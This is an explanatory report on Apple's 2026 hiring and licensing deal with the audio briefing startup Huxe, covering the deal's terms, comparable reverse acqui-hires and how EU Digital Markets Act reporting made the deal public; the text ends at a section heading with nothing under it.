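# Apple's 2026 Hiring and Licensing Deal with Huxe: Its Terms and How It Became Public

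## What was Huxe, and what happened to it in 2026?

In 2026 Apple made a deal with Huxe, a small American startup whose app turned a person's email, calendar and interests into spoken audio. Apple got a non-exclusive license to Huxe's intellectual property and the right to offer jobs to certain Huxe employees. Huxe can still use its intellectual property and license it to others, and Apple did not buy the company. The deal is dated June 9, 2026. It reached the press on October 9 through a public list of deals that the European Commission keeps under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that puts special duties on the largest digital platforms.

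Huxe shut down its app in late May 2026, less than a year after the first users got access.

### From NotebookLM to Huxe

Raiza Martin, Jason Spielman and Stephen Hughes founded Huxe in late 2024, with Martin as chief executive, according to a company profile from AI Engineer, a conference organizer. All three had been on the Google team behind NotebookLM, which Google has since renamed Gemini Notebook. NotebookLM summarizes documents that users upload and answers questions about them. Its Audio Overviews feature, which spread widely online, can turn the documents into a podcast-like conversation between two synthetic voices. Scott (2026) wrote in *Apple (NASDAQ: AAPL) Acqui-Hires Team And Licenses Technology From Personalized Podcast Startup Huxe* that the Huxe founders had worked on this feature.

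Huxe kept NotebookLM's audio and dropped most of its other features. Martin said NotebookLM suits deep work on a fixed body of material, while Huxe was meant for continuous listening to new material, as the podcast network TWiT reported in *Can AI Curate Your Perfect Daily Briefing*. Huxe users were supposed to be able to press play while brushing their teeth, without first collecting sources as NotebookLM requires.

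The app's main feature was the daily briefing. Users connected an email account and a calendar, and each morning the app read out a briefing based on both, along with news that matched their interests. Huxe advertised the briefing on its App Store page as about five minutes of audio. The company later added support for CarPlay (Apple's system for using iPhone apps on a car's screen), a link to the user's X account, and a way to choose among shared Google calendars.

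Two other features went beyond the user's own day. Huxe's DeepCasts let a user ask about almost anything, such as the history of Victorian architecture, and get a podcast-style explanation made on the spot. Its "live stations" were audio feeds on a chosen subject that the app kept updating. Mendes (2026), in *Apple acqui-hires AI startup founded by former NotebookLM developers*, gave news and sports as examples. Users could also build their own channels from Reddit, particular blogs or RSS feeds, or uploaded text.

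Users could also interrupt the voice to ask for a simpler version, more technical detail or another subject, and the audio changed accordingly. The screen showed matching information while the voice spoke.

All this required access to private material. In the privacy section of its App Store page, Huxe listed contact information, user content, identifiers and usage data among the data it might collect and link to a person's identity. This is unsurprising for an app that went through people's inboxes, but it makes the company's later promises about deleting data somewhat more important.

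### Launch, funding and shutdown

Huxe opened to invited users in June 2025 and to everyone that September, according to *Apple holt sich Team und Technik des KI-Startups Huxe* (Bergmann, 2026), an article on the German news site Apfelpage. The general release came with about $4.6 million in funding.

TechCrunch named the venture firms Conviction and Genius Ventures among Huxe's investors, along with Dylan Field, chief executive of the design-software company Figma, and Jeff Dean, chief scientist at Google, the founders' former employer.

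Huxe was a free app, and it is hard to say how many people used it. Its App Store page showed 269 ratings, with an average of 4.6 out of 5. Most people never rate an app, so the number of ratings is only a weak hint of the audience's size.

On May 20, 2026 Spotify presented its own feature for generating podcasts with AI. The next day Huxe announced that it was closing. In a notice on its website, Huxe (2026) set out the steps:

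- On May 21 the company took the app out of Apple's App Store and Google's Play Store. Copies already on people's phones would go on working for seven days.
- On May 28, at 10 a.m. Pacific Time, the service would end. The app would stay on the phone until its owner removed it, but its features would stop working and no more audio would play.
- On May 29 Huxe would permanently delete all user data.

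If Huxe kept to that schedule, the briefings, inbox data and listening histories were gone eleven days before the date of the Apple deal.

Huxe gave no reason for closing. It wrote that "the team is moving on to new things" and that it would not continue developing the product. It did not mention Apple or any other company that might take on its staff or technology.

Commentators had their own explanation for the closure, which was competition from much larger companies. *Turned Into A Feature*, a piece on Huxe in the startup newsletter Failory, argued that a personalized podcast could no longer support a company because it had become one more feature of services people already used, with Google, Spotify and Amazon all offering something similar. Scott likewise cited the closure and Spotify's announcement as signs of how crowded the field had become.

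The argument is plausible. Spotify already had the listeners, and Google already had the mail and calendars that Huxe had to ask its users to connect. A free app that makes new audio for each listener also runs up computing costs as it grows, which is hard for a company with $4.6 million in funding. But the one-day gap between the two announcements is weak evidence that Spotify's launch caused the shutdown, because a team is unlikely to decide to close its product and plan a three-stage shutdown overnight. The launch may have confirmed a decision the founders had already made, or it may have had nothing to do with it.

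Huxe's talks with Apple may also have contributed to the shutdown. Only nineteen days separate the shutdown notice from June 9, and Scott inferred from this that the two companies were well into their talks before Huxe wound down. If so, the founders may have closed the app partly because they expected to move to Apple. That is also an inference from the dates, and the first explanation could still be true, since a startup that sees large platforms entering its market has more reason to consider an offer from one of them. Neither Huxe nor Apple has said whether the decision to close came before their talks began.

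### Shares, assets and contracts

Closing an app does not dissolve the company that made it, so Huxe AI, Inc. could still own code and other intellectual property after May 29, and still have employees whom another company might want. A larger company can get the intellectual property and the employees in several ways, and who owns what afterwards depends on which way it chooses.

A buyer can acquire a company by purchasing its shares from the shareholders, who in Huxe's case would have been the founders, the investors and anyone else with stock. The company remains the same legal entity and keeps its software, staff and debts, so the buyer gets all of these, along with the risk of lawsuits that nobody has filed yet.

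The buyer can instead buy assets from the company, rather than shares from its shareholders. The two sides agree on a list of what will change owner, such as code, patents or a brand name. The company keeps everything else, usually including its debts, and receives cash for what it sold. Its shareholders still own it. Staff are not normally transferred this way, so a buyer that wants them has to hire them, though in Europe employment law can transfer them when the assets amount to a working business.

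Apple made a similar deal with SigScalr, which made software for searching and monitoring the records that large computer systems produce. According to MacRumors' *Apple Acquiring SigScalr* (2026), Apple told the EU in March 2026 that it had agreed to acquire certain assets of the company and hire some of its employees. The headline describes the deal as an acquisition of SigScalr, although it covered only some of the company's assets. Reports on such deals often use loose wording like this.

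The larger company can instead license the startup's technology, which lets it use the technology without owning it, and offer jobs to the employees it wants, who can decline. The startup keeps its intellectual property and its shareholders keep their shares, though those shares may be worth much less once the team has left.

The shareholders may still get something. In May 2026 Google DeepMind agreed to hire more than 20 researchers from the startup Contextual AI, including its chief executive, Douwe Kiela, and to license its technology. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that DeepMind would pay Contextual roughly $100 million (*Google Hires Staff From AI Startup Contextual In Licensing Deal*, 2026). In such a deal the buyer pays the company, and shareholders receive money only if the company passes it on, whereas in a share purchase the buyer pays them directly.

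A deal can combine contracts with a purchase of assets, as Apple's agreement with Animato, a startup that made software for virtual avatars, did in the same year. Chowdhry (2026), in *Apple: Animato's Expertise And Intellectual Property Acquired In Structured Acqui-Hire*, described job offers to selected employees, a non-exclusive license, and a transfer of Animato's patent applications to Apple. The published terms of the Huxe deal consist of job offers and a license, with no purchase of assets.

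### From the shutdown to the October reports

The deal stayed out of the news for four months after June 9. On the morning of October 9, MacRumors published *Apple Signs Hiring and Licensing Deal With AI Podcast Startup Huxe* (2026), based on the Commission's list. Other sites that follow Apple picked up the story within hours but disagreed on what to call the deal.

AppleInsider's *Huxe's AI tools for creating podcasts from a prompt is bought by Apple* (2026) reported that Apple was buying the technology and perhaps hiring the staff. Mendes, on 9to5Mac, called the deal an "acqui-hire", a deal made mainly to obtain a company's staff, and counted it as at least the fourth AI-related deal by Apple to come to light that year. In Switzerland, Rechsteiner (2026) said plainly in *Apple lizenziert Technologie von KI-Audio-Startup «Huxe»* that the agreement was not a takeover, and Levytam (2026)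 said the same a day later in *Apple Strikes AI Audio Deal With Huxe, Founded by Former NotebookLM Developers*.

Rechsteiner and Levytam had it right. "Bought" is wrong even for the technology alone, because a non-exclusive license leaves Huxe as the owner.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| May 20 | Spotify presents its own AI podcast generation |
| May 21 | Huxe announces its closure and removes the app from both stores |
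| May 28 | The service ends at 10 a.m. Pacific Time |
| May 29 | Date set by Huxe for deleting all user data |
| June 9 | Date that the deal with Apple carries |
| October 9 | MacRumors reports the deal at 08:44 UTC; Rechsteiner, Mendes and AppleInsider follow the same day |
| October 10 | Levytam reports it as a hiring and licensing deal |
| October 11 | Scott sets the deal beside the May shutdown and Spotify's launch |

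## What did Apple get from Huxe, and what did it leave behind?

Apple got permission to recruit some of Huxe's employees and to use Huxe's technology. Both permissions look a little odd at first, because companies don't normally need permission to offer someone a job, and a license that Huxe could also give to Apple's competitors seems like little to bargain for.

### The right to offer jobs

According to the entry on the Commission's list, Apple may make job offers to certain Huxe employees. Apple therefore took the risk that the people it most wanted would decline, whereas after a share purchase, staff who dislike the new owner have to resign to leave.

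Apple could have made offers to Huxe's employees without Huxe's consent. American technology companies often recruit each other's engineers, and California, where much of the industry works, voids nearly all agreements that bar an employee from joining a competitor. Huxe's consent mainly adds protection from lawsuits.

Software startups normally have every employee sign an agreement to keep the company's secrets, even after leaving, and to give the company ownership of whatever they invent or write on the job. An engineer who leaves keeps their skill and experience but has no right to the code, even if they wrote all of it. If a former Huxe engineer built a spoken morning briefing for Apple, it would be hard to avoid drawing on what Huxe had learned about, for example, choosing which emails to read aloud. Huxe could then accuse both the engineer and Apple of misusing its trade secrets.

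Founders could also face a claim from the investors they left behind if they led a whole team to a new employer while the company got nothing, because directors and officers owe their company a duty of loyalty. Apple may have promised not to poach Huxe's staff. Startups often ask for a confidentiality agreement before showing a larger company their code and accounts, and many of these agreements forbid the larger company from hiring away staff for about a year.

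A startup can remove these legal risks by agreeing to the hiring and waiving its claims against the new employer and the departing employees. The published terms of the Huxe deal include no waiver. But the contract probably has one, because a formal right to make offers would be of little use to Apple if Huxe could later sue over the hires.

The word "certain" suggests that the two companies agreed on a list of people, or at least on a way of choosing them. The list could cover nearly everyone at Huxe or only a few engineers. Anyone not on it still worked for a company that had just closed its only known product.

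### Who has joined Apple

None of the reports on the deal identifies anyone who has moved from Huxe to Apple. Rechsteiner noted on October 9 that the entry does not show whom Apple could hire or whether anyone had already moved. Scott added that it does not show whether anyone accepted an offer. Bergmann still had no names on November 4.

The list is unlikely to include them. Its entry for the avatar startup Animato is in the future tense (Apple "will have the right" to make offers and to hire), so it was written before the hiring and cannot include the results.

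Reporters can sometimes work out the names on their own. When Apple made a deal involving invrs.io, a company working on AI-guided design of optical components, MacRumors (2026) used a LinkedIn profile to identify the company's only employee as its founder, Martin Schubert. Huxe, however, had three founders and an unknown number of other employees, so nobody can work out the names by elimination.

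Huxe's farewell line about the team "moving on to new things" could equally describe a move to Apple, a new startup or a return to Google. It is a reasonable guess that Raiza Martin, Jason Spielman and Stephen Hughes were among those Apple wanted, since their work on NotebookLM was the best-known thing about Huxe. The published evidence doesn't show whether any of them took a job at Apple.

### What a non-exclusive license permits

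A license lets someone do things that the owner of a right could otherwise sue them for doing. A license to a software company's intellectual property can cover copying and changing the company's code, and using its trade secrets and any methods it has patented.

Because Apple's license is non-exclusive, Huxe could grant the same license to Spotify or sell the rights outright. A sale would not normally hurt Apple. Under American law, a patent's buyer must honor existing licenses, and so must a copyright's buyer if the earlier license was granted in a document signed by the owner. American bankruptcy law also lets a licensee keep using patents, copyrights or trade secrets if the bankrupt owner tries to drop the contract. These protections are useful to Apple because Huxe has shut down its app and may not exist much longer.

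The license does not let Apple stop rivals from using Huxe's code. If another company copied the code without permission, normally only Huxe, or whoever had bought the rights from it, could sue.

*Avatars and Augmented Reality*, from the German technology site heise, notes that Apple's license in the Animato deal was also, "interestingly", not exclusive. It does look strange for a company of Apple's size to accept technology on terms that leave it open to everyone else.

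A non-exclusive license looks less strange if Apple also gets the people who wrote the code. Huxe's software was at most about a year and a half old, and a small team had built it for a small app. Apple would probably rewrite much of it to fit its own systems. For that, Apple needs a team that already knows which approaches failed and is free to build something similar without a lawsuit from its old employer. A non-exclusive license is enough to provide that freedom. If Spotify later licensed the same code, it would not get the team that wrote it.

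The license and the hiring also make each other more useful. The license lets Apple's new employees build on their old work instead of avoiding anything that resembles it too closely. Those employees already know the code, whereas Apple's other engineers would have to learn it, which is often slower than starting again.

Apple might regret the lack of exclusivity in two cases. The first is if Huxe holds, or later gets, a patent that competitors cannot easily work around, though nothing published suggests this. The second is if Huxe's team doesn't join Apple or doesn't stay. As heise observed, employees who join Apple through such deals sometimes leave as soon as their contracts run out, and Apple had earlier lost AI staff to better offers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. If the Huxe team also left, Apple would have aging code that its competitors could license too, and one of those competitors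 might employ the people who wrote it.

The published terms do not show how long the license lasts, whether Apple can use the technology in all its products, whether it can pass the permission on to suppliers, or whether Huxe has to hand over its source code. Handing over the code is a separate obligation from granting the right to copy it, and that right is of little use without the files. Huxe could also license only what it owned. If its app ran on other companies' language or voice models, Apple would need its own agreements with those companies to use them.

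### The Animato entry and its patent clause

The closest comparison is the Animato entry, which the Commission published in May 2026. After the job offers and the non-exclusive license, it adds that Apple will "acquire Animato's patent applications". Mendes's *Apple strikes talent and IP deal with virtual avatar startup Animato* reproduces the full entry, and MacRumors' *Apple Taps Virtual Avatar Firm Animato's Expertise and Intellectual Property* reproduces all but a closing sentence on Apple's own business.

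A patent application gives its owner no power to stop others from using the invention until the patent office grants a patent. Until then, the owner decides which claims to pursue, how to answer the examiner's objections, and whether to give up. Apple therefore became the owner of one part of Animato's intellectual property, which may eventually let it exclude others, and got only permission to use the rest.

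Apple may have wanted the applications for defense. According to ip fray's *Apple's acqui-hire deal with AI avatar startup Animato includes patent applications*, the company has brought no patent suits in more than a decade except in retaliation. Holding patents lets a company that gets sued answer with claims of its own. Apple may also have wanted to keep the applications from lapsing, which could happen if a startup whose staff had left stopped paying fees and answering letters from the patent office.

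The reported Huxe terms contain no such clause, so Apple probably did not buy any patent applications from Huxe. Apple's descriptions of its deals seem to vary with what it gets. *Apple reports deals with TrueMeeting, WhyLabs to EU regulators* (Boyce, 2025) describes two submissions Apple made under the DMA, one for acquiring assets and staff from TrueMeeting, another avatar company, and one for hiring employees from WhyLabs, which monitored AI systems. If Apple had bought patent applications, the Huxe entry would probably mention them.

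Huxe may still have filed patent applications and kept them, in which case the license to its intellectual property may well cover them. It probably had fewer than Animato, because Francesco Rossi founded Animato in October 2022, about two years before Huxe existed. Public records can't yet show whether Huxe filed any, because the American patent office generally publishes applications eighteen months after the first filing. An application that Huxe filed when it opened to invited users in June 2025 would become public only around December 2026. Apple could also buy applications from Huxe later, under a separate agreement.

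### What the published terms leave out

The Huxe entry leaves out several things people would expect to learn about a takeover, some because Apple did not get them and others because the list does not include such details.

- There is no purchase of shares.
- There is no transfer of the code.
- There is no mention of user data. A license to intellectual property would not by itself hand over people's emails and calendars. Huxe's shutdown notice promised to delete them before the date of the deal, but it is not proof that the deletion took place.
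- There is no price. Apple has to give the Commission a value or an estimate, but the public list leaves it out, and Bergmann found no figure elsewhere.
- There is no intended use. Scott suggested that Apple might build similar features into its Podcasts app, while Bergmann thought that audio would suit voice assistants such as Siri.

The guesses about Podcasts and Siri are both sensible, but they are based on what the Huxe app did, and Apple might assign the people it hired to something else. Even if Apple does want the technology for one of these products, the result could take a long time, because such deals often take years to lead to a product, as heise noted in its article on Animato.

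### Where a license fee would go

Any license fee would go to Huxe rather than to its shareholders, and the company would have to pay its debts first. The amount left for investors and founders would depend on the size of the fee. In the following hypothetical example, the only real number is the $4.6 million that Huxe raised, and neither fee is an estimate of what Apple paid.

This example assumes that investors put in the whole $4.6 million in exchange for preferred stock, which venture investors usually get. Preferred stock typically carries a liquidation preference, a right to get the original investment back before holders of common stock (mostly founders and employees) receive anything. The example also assumes that the investors may give up this preference and convert their shares into common stock, which would give them 20% of the company. Finally, it assumes that Huxe owes creditors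 $400,000, has no other money, pays no tax on the fee, and dissolves after the deal.

With a fee of $3 million, the creditors take their $400,000 first. The remaining $2.6 million is less than the investors put in, so their preference entitles them to all of it. They still lose $2 million of their investment, and the founders and employees get nothing for their shares.

With a fee of $30 million, $29.6 million remains after the creditors are paid. The investors can either take back their $4.6 million or convert and take 20% of the remainder, which is $5.92 million. They convert, and the other 80% goes to the founders and employees.

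| Who gets the money | Fee of $3 million | Fee of $30 million |
|---|---|---|
| Creditors | $0.4 million | $0.4 million |
| Investors with preferred stock | $2.6 million | $5.92 million |
| Founders and employees with common stock | $0 | $23.68 million |

On these assumptions, common stock is worth nothing until the fee passes $5 million, the sum of the debts and the preference. Between $5 million and $23.4 million, the investors get their money back, and each dollar above $5 million goes to the founders and employees. Above $23.4 million, the investors do better by converting to common stock.

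Much of this depends on the assumption that Huxe dissolves. In a takeover, the preference usually applies automatically, because the typical startup charter treats a merger, or a sale or exclusive license of substantially all the company's assets, as if the company were being wound up. A non-exclusive license is not normally treated this way. Huxe could therefore keep the fee and spend it on a new product, and the investors would have to wait for a dissolution, a dividend or an offer to buy back their shares.

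Founders and employees who join the larger company can also receive salaries, signing bonuses and stock from it, none of which passes through the startup or its creditors. In the $3 million case, a founder whose Huxe shares had become worthless might still do well from the job offer. This puts founders and investors somewhat at odds, because if Apple's total outlay stayed the same, investors would have no claim to any money it moved from the license fee into pay packages. Investors might accept this if the alternative was a closed app and no fee.

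## Was the deal a reverse acqui-hire?

By its published terms, Apple's deal with Huxe was a reverse acqui-hire, in which a larger company hires a startup's staff and licenses its technology but does not buy the startup. Huxe, however, was a tiny company that had just closed its app, while the deals that made the term well known involved startups worth a billion dollars or more, with products still on the market.

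### What the press called it

AppleInsider's word "bought" fits the terms worst. An alternative headline on the same page, *Apple buys an AI app that automatically generates whole podcasts* (2026), even describes Apple as buying the app itself, which had been out of service for more than four months.

Rechsteiner and Levytam described the deal as a license and job offers instead of a takeover, which matches the terms. Chawake (2026) wrote in *Apple’s Huxe deal could pave the way for AI-generated podcasts* that Apple had "signed a deal" with the startup, which is also accurate but tells readers little.

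The label "acqui-hire" is harder to judge. Mendes used it without qualification. Bergmann used the subheading "acqui-hire instead of takeover", which would be contradictory under the word's older meaning, a kind of takeover. Scott wrote "acqui-hires" in the headline and "reverse acqui-hire" in the text. Only "reverse acqui-hire" distinguishes this deal from an ordinary purchase of a company.

### What the two terms mean

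The classic account is Coyle and Polsky's *Acqui-hiring* (2013), which is based on interviews with entrepreneurs, investors, buyers' representatives and lawyers in Silicon Valley. In the deals they studied, a large technology company bought a startup for its engineers and had little interest in its projects or assets.

Coyle and Polsky were puzzled that buyers purchased startups to get their engineers, since California law lets engineers change employers freely and a buyer could have hired them without buying the company. They attributed this mainly to social norms. According to Hutchinson's summary of their argument in *The Rise of the Pracquisition* (2026), founders gained more prestige from selling a startup than from quitting one, and they wanted their investors to feel fairly treated. A sale also had a tax advantage, because the money engineers received for their shares counted as capital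 gains rather than pay.

In *No Exit*, Broughman, Wansley and Weinstein (2025) describe a reverse acqui-hire as a deal in which a startup's founders and engineers quit together and a large company hires them at once, without buying the startup. The large company also pays what remains of the startup generously for a non-exclusive license. The payment is officially for the technology, but they argue that its real purpose is to pay off the startup's investors. Competition on the Merits' *Do Reverse Acquihires Really Evade Antitrust Review?*, an antitrust newsletter article, adds that the startup usually promises not to sue over the hiring.

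No statute defines "reverse acqui-hire," and people use the term differently. ProMarket, an online publication on competition policy, uses "reverse" to mean that the buyer takes the staff out of the company instead of absorbing the company to get them. The newsletter Innovest uses it to mean that buyers now pursue promising startups at high prices, whereas they used to pick up struggling ones cheaply. Huxe's deal fits ProMarket's definition but probably not Innovest's, since Huxe had just given up its product.

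Others avoid the term. According to Mondaq's *AI Acquihires Under Fire*, Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has called deals of this kind simply "acquihires". Hutchinson prefers "pracquisition", short for "practically an acquisition", and also lists "HALO", for "hire and license out".

### The deals that set the pattern

Microsoft's March 2024 deal with Inflection AI became the model for later ones. Inflection made a chatbot called Pi, had raised more than $1.5 billion, and was valued at $4 billion. *When a Mass Resignation Becomes a Merger* (Fridman, 2026) says that Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, who had built the company, left for Microsoft with nearly all of its roughly seventy employees. *Reverse Acquihires in AI* (Haekens, 2026) says that only two employees stayed. Microsoft paid $620 million for a license and $30 million for Inflection's promise not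 to sue over the hiring. Inflection then appointed new leaders and turned to selling its technology to businesses.

That August, Google paid $2.7 billion in a similar deal with Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters and which had last been valued at $1 billion. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, went to Google, and Fridman says thirty employees went with them. Hutchinson notes that people who worked on AI at Google told the *Wall Street Journal* they didn't know what Google would do with the licensed technology. This suggests that Google was paying mostly for the people. Character.AI kept its chatbot service running without its founders.

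OpenAI tried to buy Windsurf, which made an AI coding tool, at a valuation of $3 billion, but the purchase fell through. In July 2025 Google hired Windsurf's founders and their core team and paid $2.4 billion for a non-exclusive license. According to *The Rise of Reverse Acquihires*, an article from the venture capital firm Founder Collective, most of the staff stayed behind in a company without leaders, and Cognition, another AI coding company, bought it within days.

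The largest of these deals came in December 2025, when Nvidia agreed to pay a reported $20 billion to license technology from Groq, a designer of chips for running AI models. The Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that Groq's founder Jonathan Ross, its president Sunny Madra, and roughly 80% of its engineers reportedly moved to Nvidia. Groq remained an independent company.

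### How Huxe compares

| Startup and larger company | Date | Reported sum | Who moved | The startup afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection, Microsoft | March 2024 | $650 million | Two founders and nearly all staff | New leaders, selling to businesses |
| Character.AI, Google | August 2024 | $2.7 billion | Two founders and 30 employees | Independent, with its chatbots still running |
| Windsurf, Google | July 2025 | $2.4 billion | Founders and core team | Cognition bought it within days |
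| Groq, Nvidia | December 2025 | $20 billion | Founder, president and about 80% of engineers | Independent |
| Huxe, Apple | June 2026 | Not public | Not public | App closed, no new business reported |

The Huxe deal has the same legal form as the other four. In each, the larger company arranged to hire staff, took a license, and left the startup's shares with their owners. If nobody accepted Apple's offers, though, Apple got only a license, and "reverse acqui-hire" would not really describe the result.

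The four large startups all had a product when they made their deals, and some business continued afterwards, though Windsurf's soon had a new owner. Huxe, by contrast, had closed its app twelve days before the date of its deal, and no report mentions a new product or new managers. Nobody has published a price, so it is impossible to tell whether Apple paid a premium or a token sum.

Huxe's situation before the deal looks more like that of a startup in an old-fashioned acqui-hire. Broughman and colleagues write that startups traditionally turned to acqui-hires when they couldn't raise more money and were close to liquidation. They note that Inflection and Character.AI, by contrast, were "unicorns", private startups worth at least a billion dollars, and were not about to close. Huxe had raised $4.6 million. It is unknown whether Huxe was running out of money, but it had stopped working on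 its only known product.

Apple's earlier deal with WhyLabs, which monitored AI systems, is a closer match than any of the four. According to the entry on the Commission's list, quoted in GeekWire's *Founders at Seattle startup WhyLabs join Apple following under-the-radar acquisition*, the deal gave Apple the right to make offers to certain employees in the Americas and a non-exclusive license to all of the company's intellectual property. WhyLabs also announced that it was "discontinuing operations" and released its platform as open-source software. Its former chief executive, Alessya Visnjic, and three colleagues later listed jobs at Apple on LinkedIn. GeekWire called the deal an acquisition, although the quoted terms don't include a purchase of the company.

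"Reverse acqui-hire" is a fair name for the form of the Huxe deal, but it could mislead readers into thinking that Apple emptied out a thriving competitor or paid hundreds of millions of dollars. Calling it a hiring and licensing deal avoids both problems.

### Why companies choose this form

Speed is one reason. Hutchinson points out that the two sides don't have to negotiate a merger agreement and avoid the waiting period that American law imposes on large acquisitions. In AI, where companies compete for a small number of researchers, a delay of several months can put a company at a disadvantage.

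The larger company can also choose whom it wants, and the people it chooses can refuse, which may affect how long they stay. *Organizational Mismatch* (Kim, 2020) uses US Census data to compare employees who joined a company because it bought their startup with the company's regular hires. The acquired workers were more likely to leave, which Kim attributes to their having had no say in the move. Kim studied ordinary acquisitions, so the result doesn't prove that people stay longer after a reverse acqui-hire, but it gives a buyer some reason to prefer individual offers.

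The startup's liabilities also stay with the startup. Huxe's could have included privacy claims, because its app read people's emails and calendars. A buyer of the whole company would have taken on that risk for a product that no longer existed.

The most disputed reason for using this form is to avoid merger review. Broughman and colleagues argue that buyers in the large AI deals used it as "an end run around the antitrust laws", not to save time or money. Competition on the Merits rejects this, arguing that the form gives the buyer a quick and certain closing but no immunity, because American agencies can investigate a deal and sue over it even if nobody had to report it.

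Avoiding regulatory review in the United States is a weak explanation for the deal's structure. Companies must report acquisitions there above roughly $134 million in 2026, according to the Progressive Policy Institute. Huxe had raised $4.6 million and closed its app, so it was unlikely to sell for that much, and Apple probably could have bought the whole company without reporting it to American agencies. Scott wrote that deals like this one let large companies avoid scrutiny, but that is a general explanation for such deals, not evidence of Apple's motive.

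Apple has not said why it structured the Huxe deal this way. The most likely reasons seem to be that it could choose which staff to hire and avoid taking on the company's liabilities, since these apply to a small, closed startup as much as to a large one. Apple may also have seen little point in owning a company whose product was gone.

### The people left behind

The main complaint about reverse acqui-hires is that they benefit some people at a startup and abandon the rest. The founders and the engineers who move can get large pay packages, while their former colleagues keep stock in a company that has lost its best people. Fridman quotes a venture capitalist who compared the company left behind to a "ghost ship", and writes that its stock often becomes worthless.

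The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organization, worries about the effect on recruiting. People join startups partly in the hope of a large payout if the company succeeds. They have less reason to do so if the founders can leave with most of the gains.

Apple has also left some of a startup's employees out of a deal. In October 2025, it was taking on staff and technology from Prompt AI, a computer-vision startup with eleven employees. Prompt's leaders told the team that some would join Apple and the others would get reduced pay while they looked for work, according to a CNBC report summarized in iClarified's *Apple Snaps Up Prompt AI to Strengthen Smart Home and AI Teams* (2025).

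Defenders of such deals can reply that the alternative is sometimes worse. Broughman and colleagues, who are otherwise critical, accept that a traditional acqui-hire can leave everyone better off if the startup would have closed without it, because the engineers get jobs and the investors get some money. This defense fits Huxe better than Inflection, which had plenty of money and a growing product. It would be much weaker if Huxe closed its app because the founders expected offers from Apple, but the published dates don't show whether that was the reason.

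Investors had a similar complaint before reverse acqui-hires existed. In a *Hastings Law Journal* note, Nolan argued that even traditional acqui-hires harm a startup's shareholders, and that courts should more strictly examine a board's decision to accept one. Coyle and Polsky predicted in 2013 that a norm would develop under which investors at least got their money back. Something like this happened when Amazon hired the founders of the startup Adept in June 2024. Adept's investors had put in $414 million, and Hutchinson reports that they recovered only that amount.

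Inflection's investors reportedly did a little better. Hutchinson cites an estimate that the earlier investors would get 1.5 times their $225 million and the later ones 1.1 times their $1.3 billion. These figures need caution because they total about $1.77 billion, far more than the $650 million Microsoft paid. If the estimate is right, much of the money must have come from elsewhere, perhaps from cash Inflection had not yet spent. The investors also kept their shares in the company, according to EquityZen, a marketplace for private-company shares.

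Later investors tend to do worse because they buy in at a higher valuation. If they paid a price based on a future sale for billions, a license fee that only returns their original stake is disappointing.

Hutchinson argues that investors should protect themselves by contract. They could ask for a veto over any deal that has the effect of a sale, or for the right to seek a higher bidder when someone proposes a reverse acqui-hire. They could also have the startup's charter treat such a deal as a liquidation, which would trigger their right to be repaid first. She also suggests that investors could take a share of what the founders earn later, wherever they work, an idea she borrows from Hollywood, where agents take a share of a star's earnings.

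Founders with several offers of funding may refuse such terms, and Hutchinson concedes that the broader veto rights are unusual in practice. But Huxe announced its $4.6 million in funding in September 2025, well over a year after Microsoft's deal with Inflection, so its investors had reason to know about the risk. Whether they asked for any of these protections is not public.

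## How did an EU database make the deal public four months later?

The DMA requires Apple to tell the European Commission about many of its deals before carrying them out. The Commission later publishes a short summary of each on a public website. Apple told the Commission about the Huxe deal on June 9, 2026. The Commission waits at least four months before publishing a summary, so the earliest this one could have appeared was October 9, the day the deal reached the press.

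### What Apple has to report

The reporting duty in Article 14 of the DMA applies only to gatekeepers, the companies the Commission has designated because so many businesses rely on their platforms to reach customers. Apple has been one since September 2023. Gatekeepers had six months to start complying with most of the DMA's rules, but they had to report deals as soon as they were designated, according to the European Commission's *Annual report on Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2025).

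Paragraph 1 of Article 14 covers any "intended concentration" in which the target, or one of the merging companies, provides digital services or enables the collection of data. In EU merger law, a concentration is a lasting change of control over all or part of a business. Article 14 applies to deals of any size, including those too small for merger rules to cover. Those rules usually apply only above a certain turnover or price, and a startup as small as Huxe would fall well short of most such limits.

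Whether job offers and a non-exclusive license count as a concentration is a harder legal question, and Apple's notice does not settle it. Apple has good reason to report even doubtful cases, because sending a notice takes only some paperwork and the Commission can fine a gatekeeper up to 1% of its worldwide annual turnover for failing to report a deal. For Apple, the maximum fine would be more than $4 billion.

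Paragraph 1 also requires the gatekeeper to send its notice after the parties conclude their agreement and before they carry it out. It sets no deadline in days and doesn't make the gatekeeper wait for a reply. Unless some other law required approval, Apple could have begun hiring Huxe's staff the day after it sent the notice.

Paragraph 2 lists what the notice must contain. The gatekeeper fills in a template and emails it to a dedicated address, according to the European Commission's *Questions and answers* on the DMA.

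Paragraph 3 applies when a deal leaves the gatekeeper with another platform that has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. The gatekeeper must then tell the Commission within two months of carrying out the deal. Huxe's closed app was far smaller than that.

Under paragraph 4, the Commission must pass the information to the authorities of EU member countries and publish a list of reported acquisitions every year, while protecting the companies' business secrets. Paragraph 5 lets those authorities use the information to ask the Commission to examine a deal under merger law.

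### What the Commission doesn't publish

The public summary is much shorter than the notice. The Commission's *Questions and answers* says it should contain basic information, such as who the companies are, what they do, what kind of deal it is, and the reasons for it. The table compares these contents with what Article 14 requires in the notice.

| Required in the notice | Expected in the public summary |
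|---|---|
| Names of the companies | Yes |
| Their fields of activity | Yes |
| Nature of the deal and the reasons for it | Yes |
| Value of the deal, or an estimate | No |
| The companies' turnover, in the EU and worldwide | No |
| EU countries that the deal concerns | No |
| Turnover and user numbers of any major platform involved | No |

The national authorities should have the value of the Huxe deal too, because paragraph 4 covers any information in the notice.

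Getting the figure from the Commission would be difficult. EU law lets people request Commission documents, but the Commission can refuse if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests. It refused to give a lawyer for ByteDance, TikTok's owner, documents about the company's designation as a gatekeeper, and the EU's General Court dismissed the lawyer's challenge in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026). Those documents were of a different kind, but a request for the price of a private deal would probably fail too.

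The template has a separate section for the public summary, so the gatekeeper's lawyers probably write the wording on the list. That would explain why the entries are precise about legal terms but vague about motives. The summary is supposed to include the deal's rationale, but Scott found nothing in the Huxe entry about what Apple intends to do with the technology.

### How reporters found the entry

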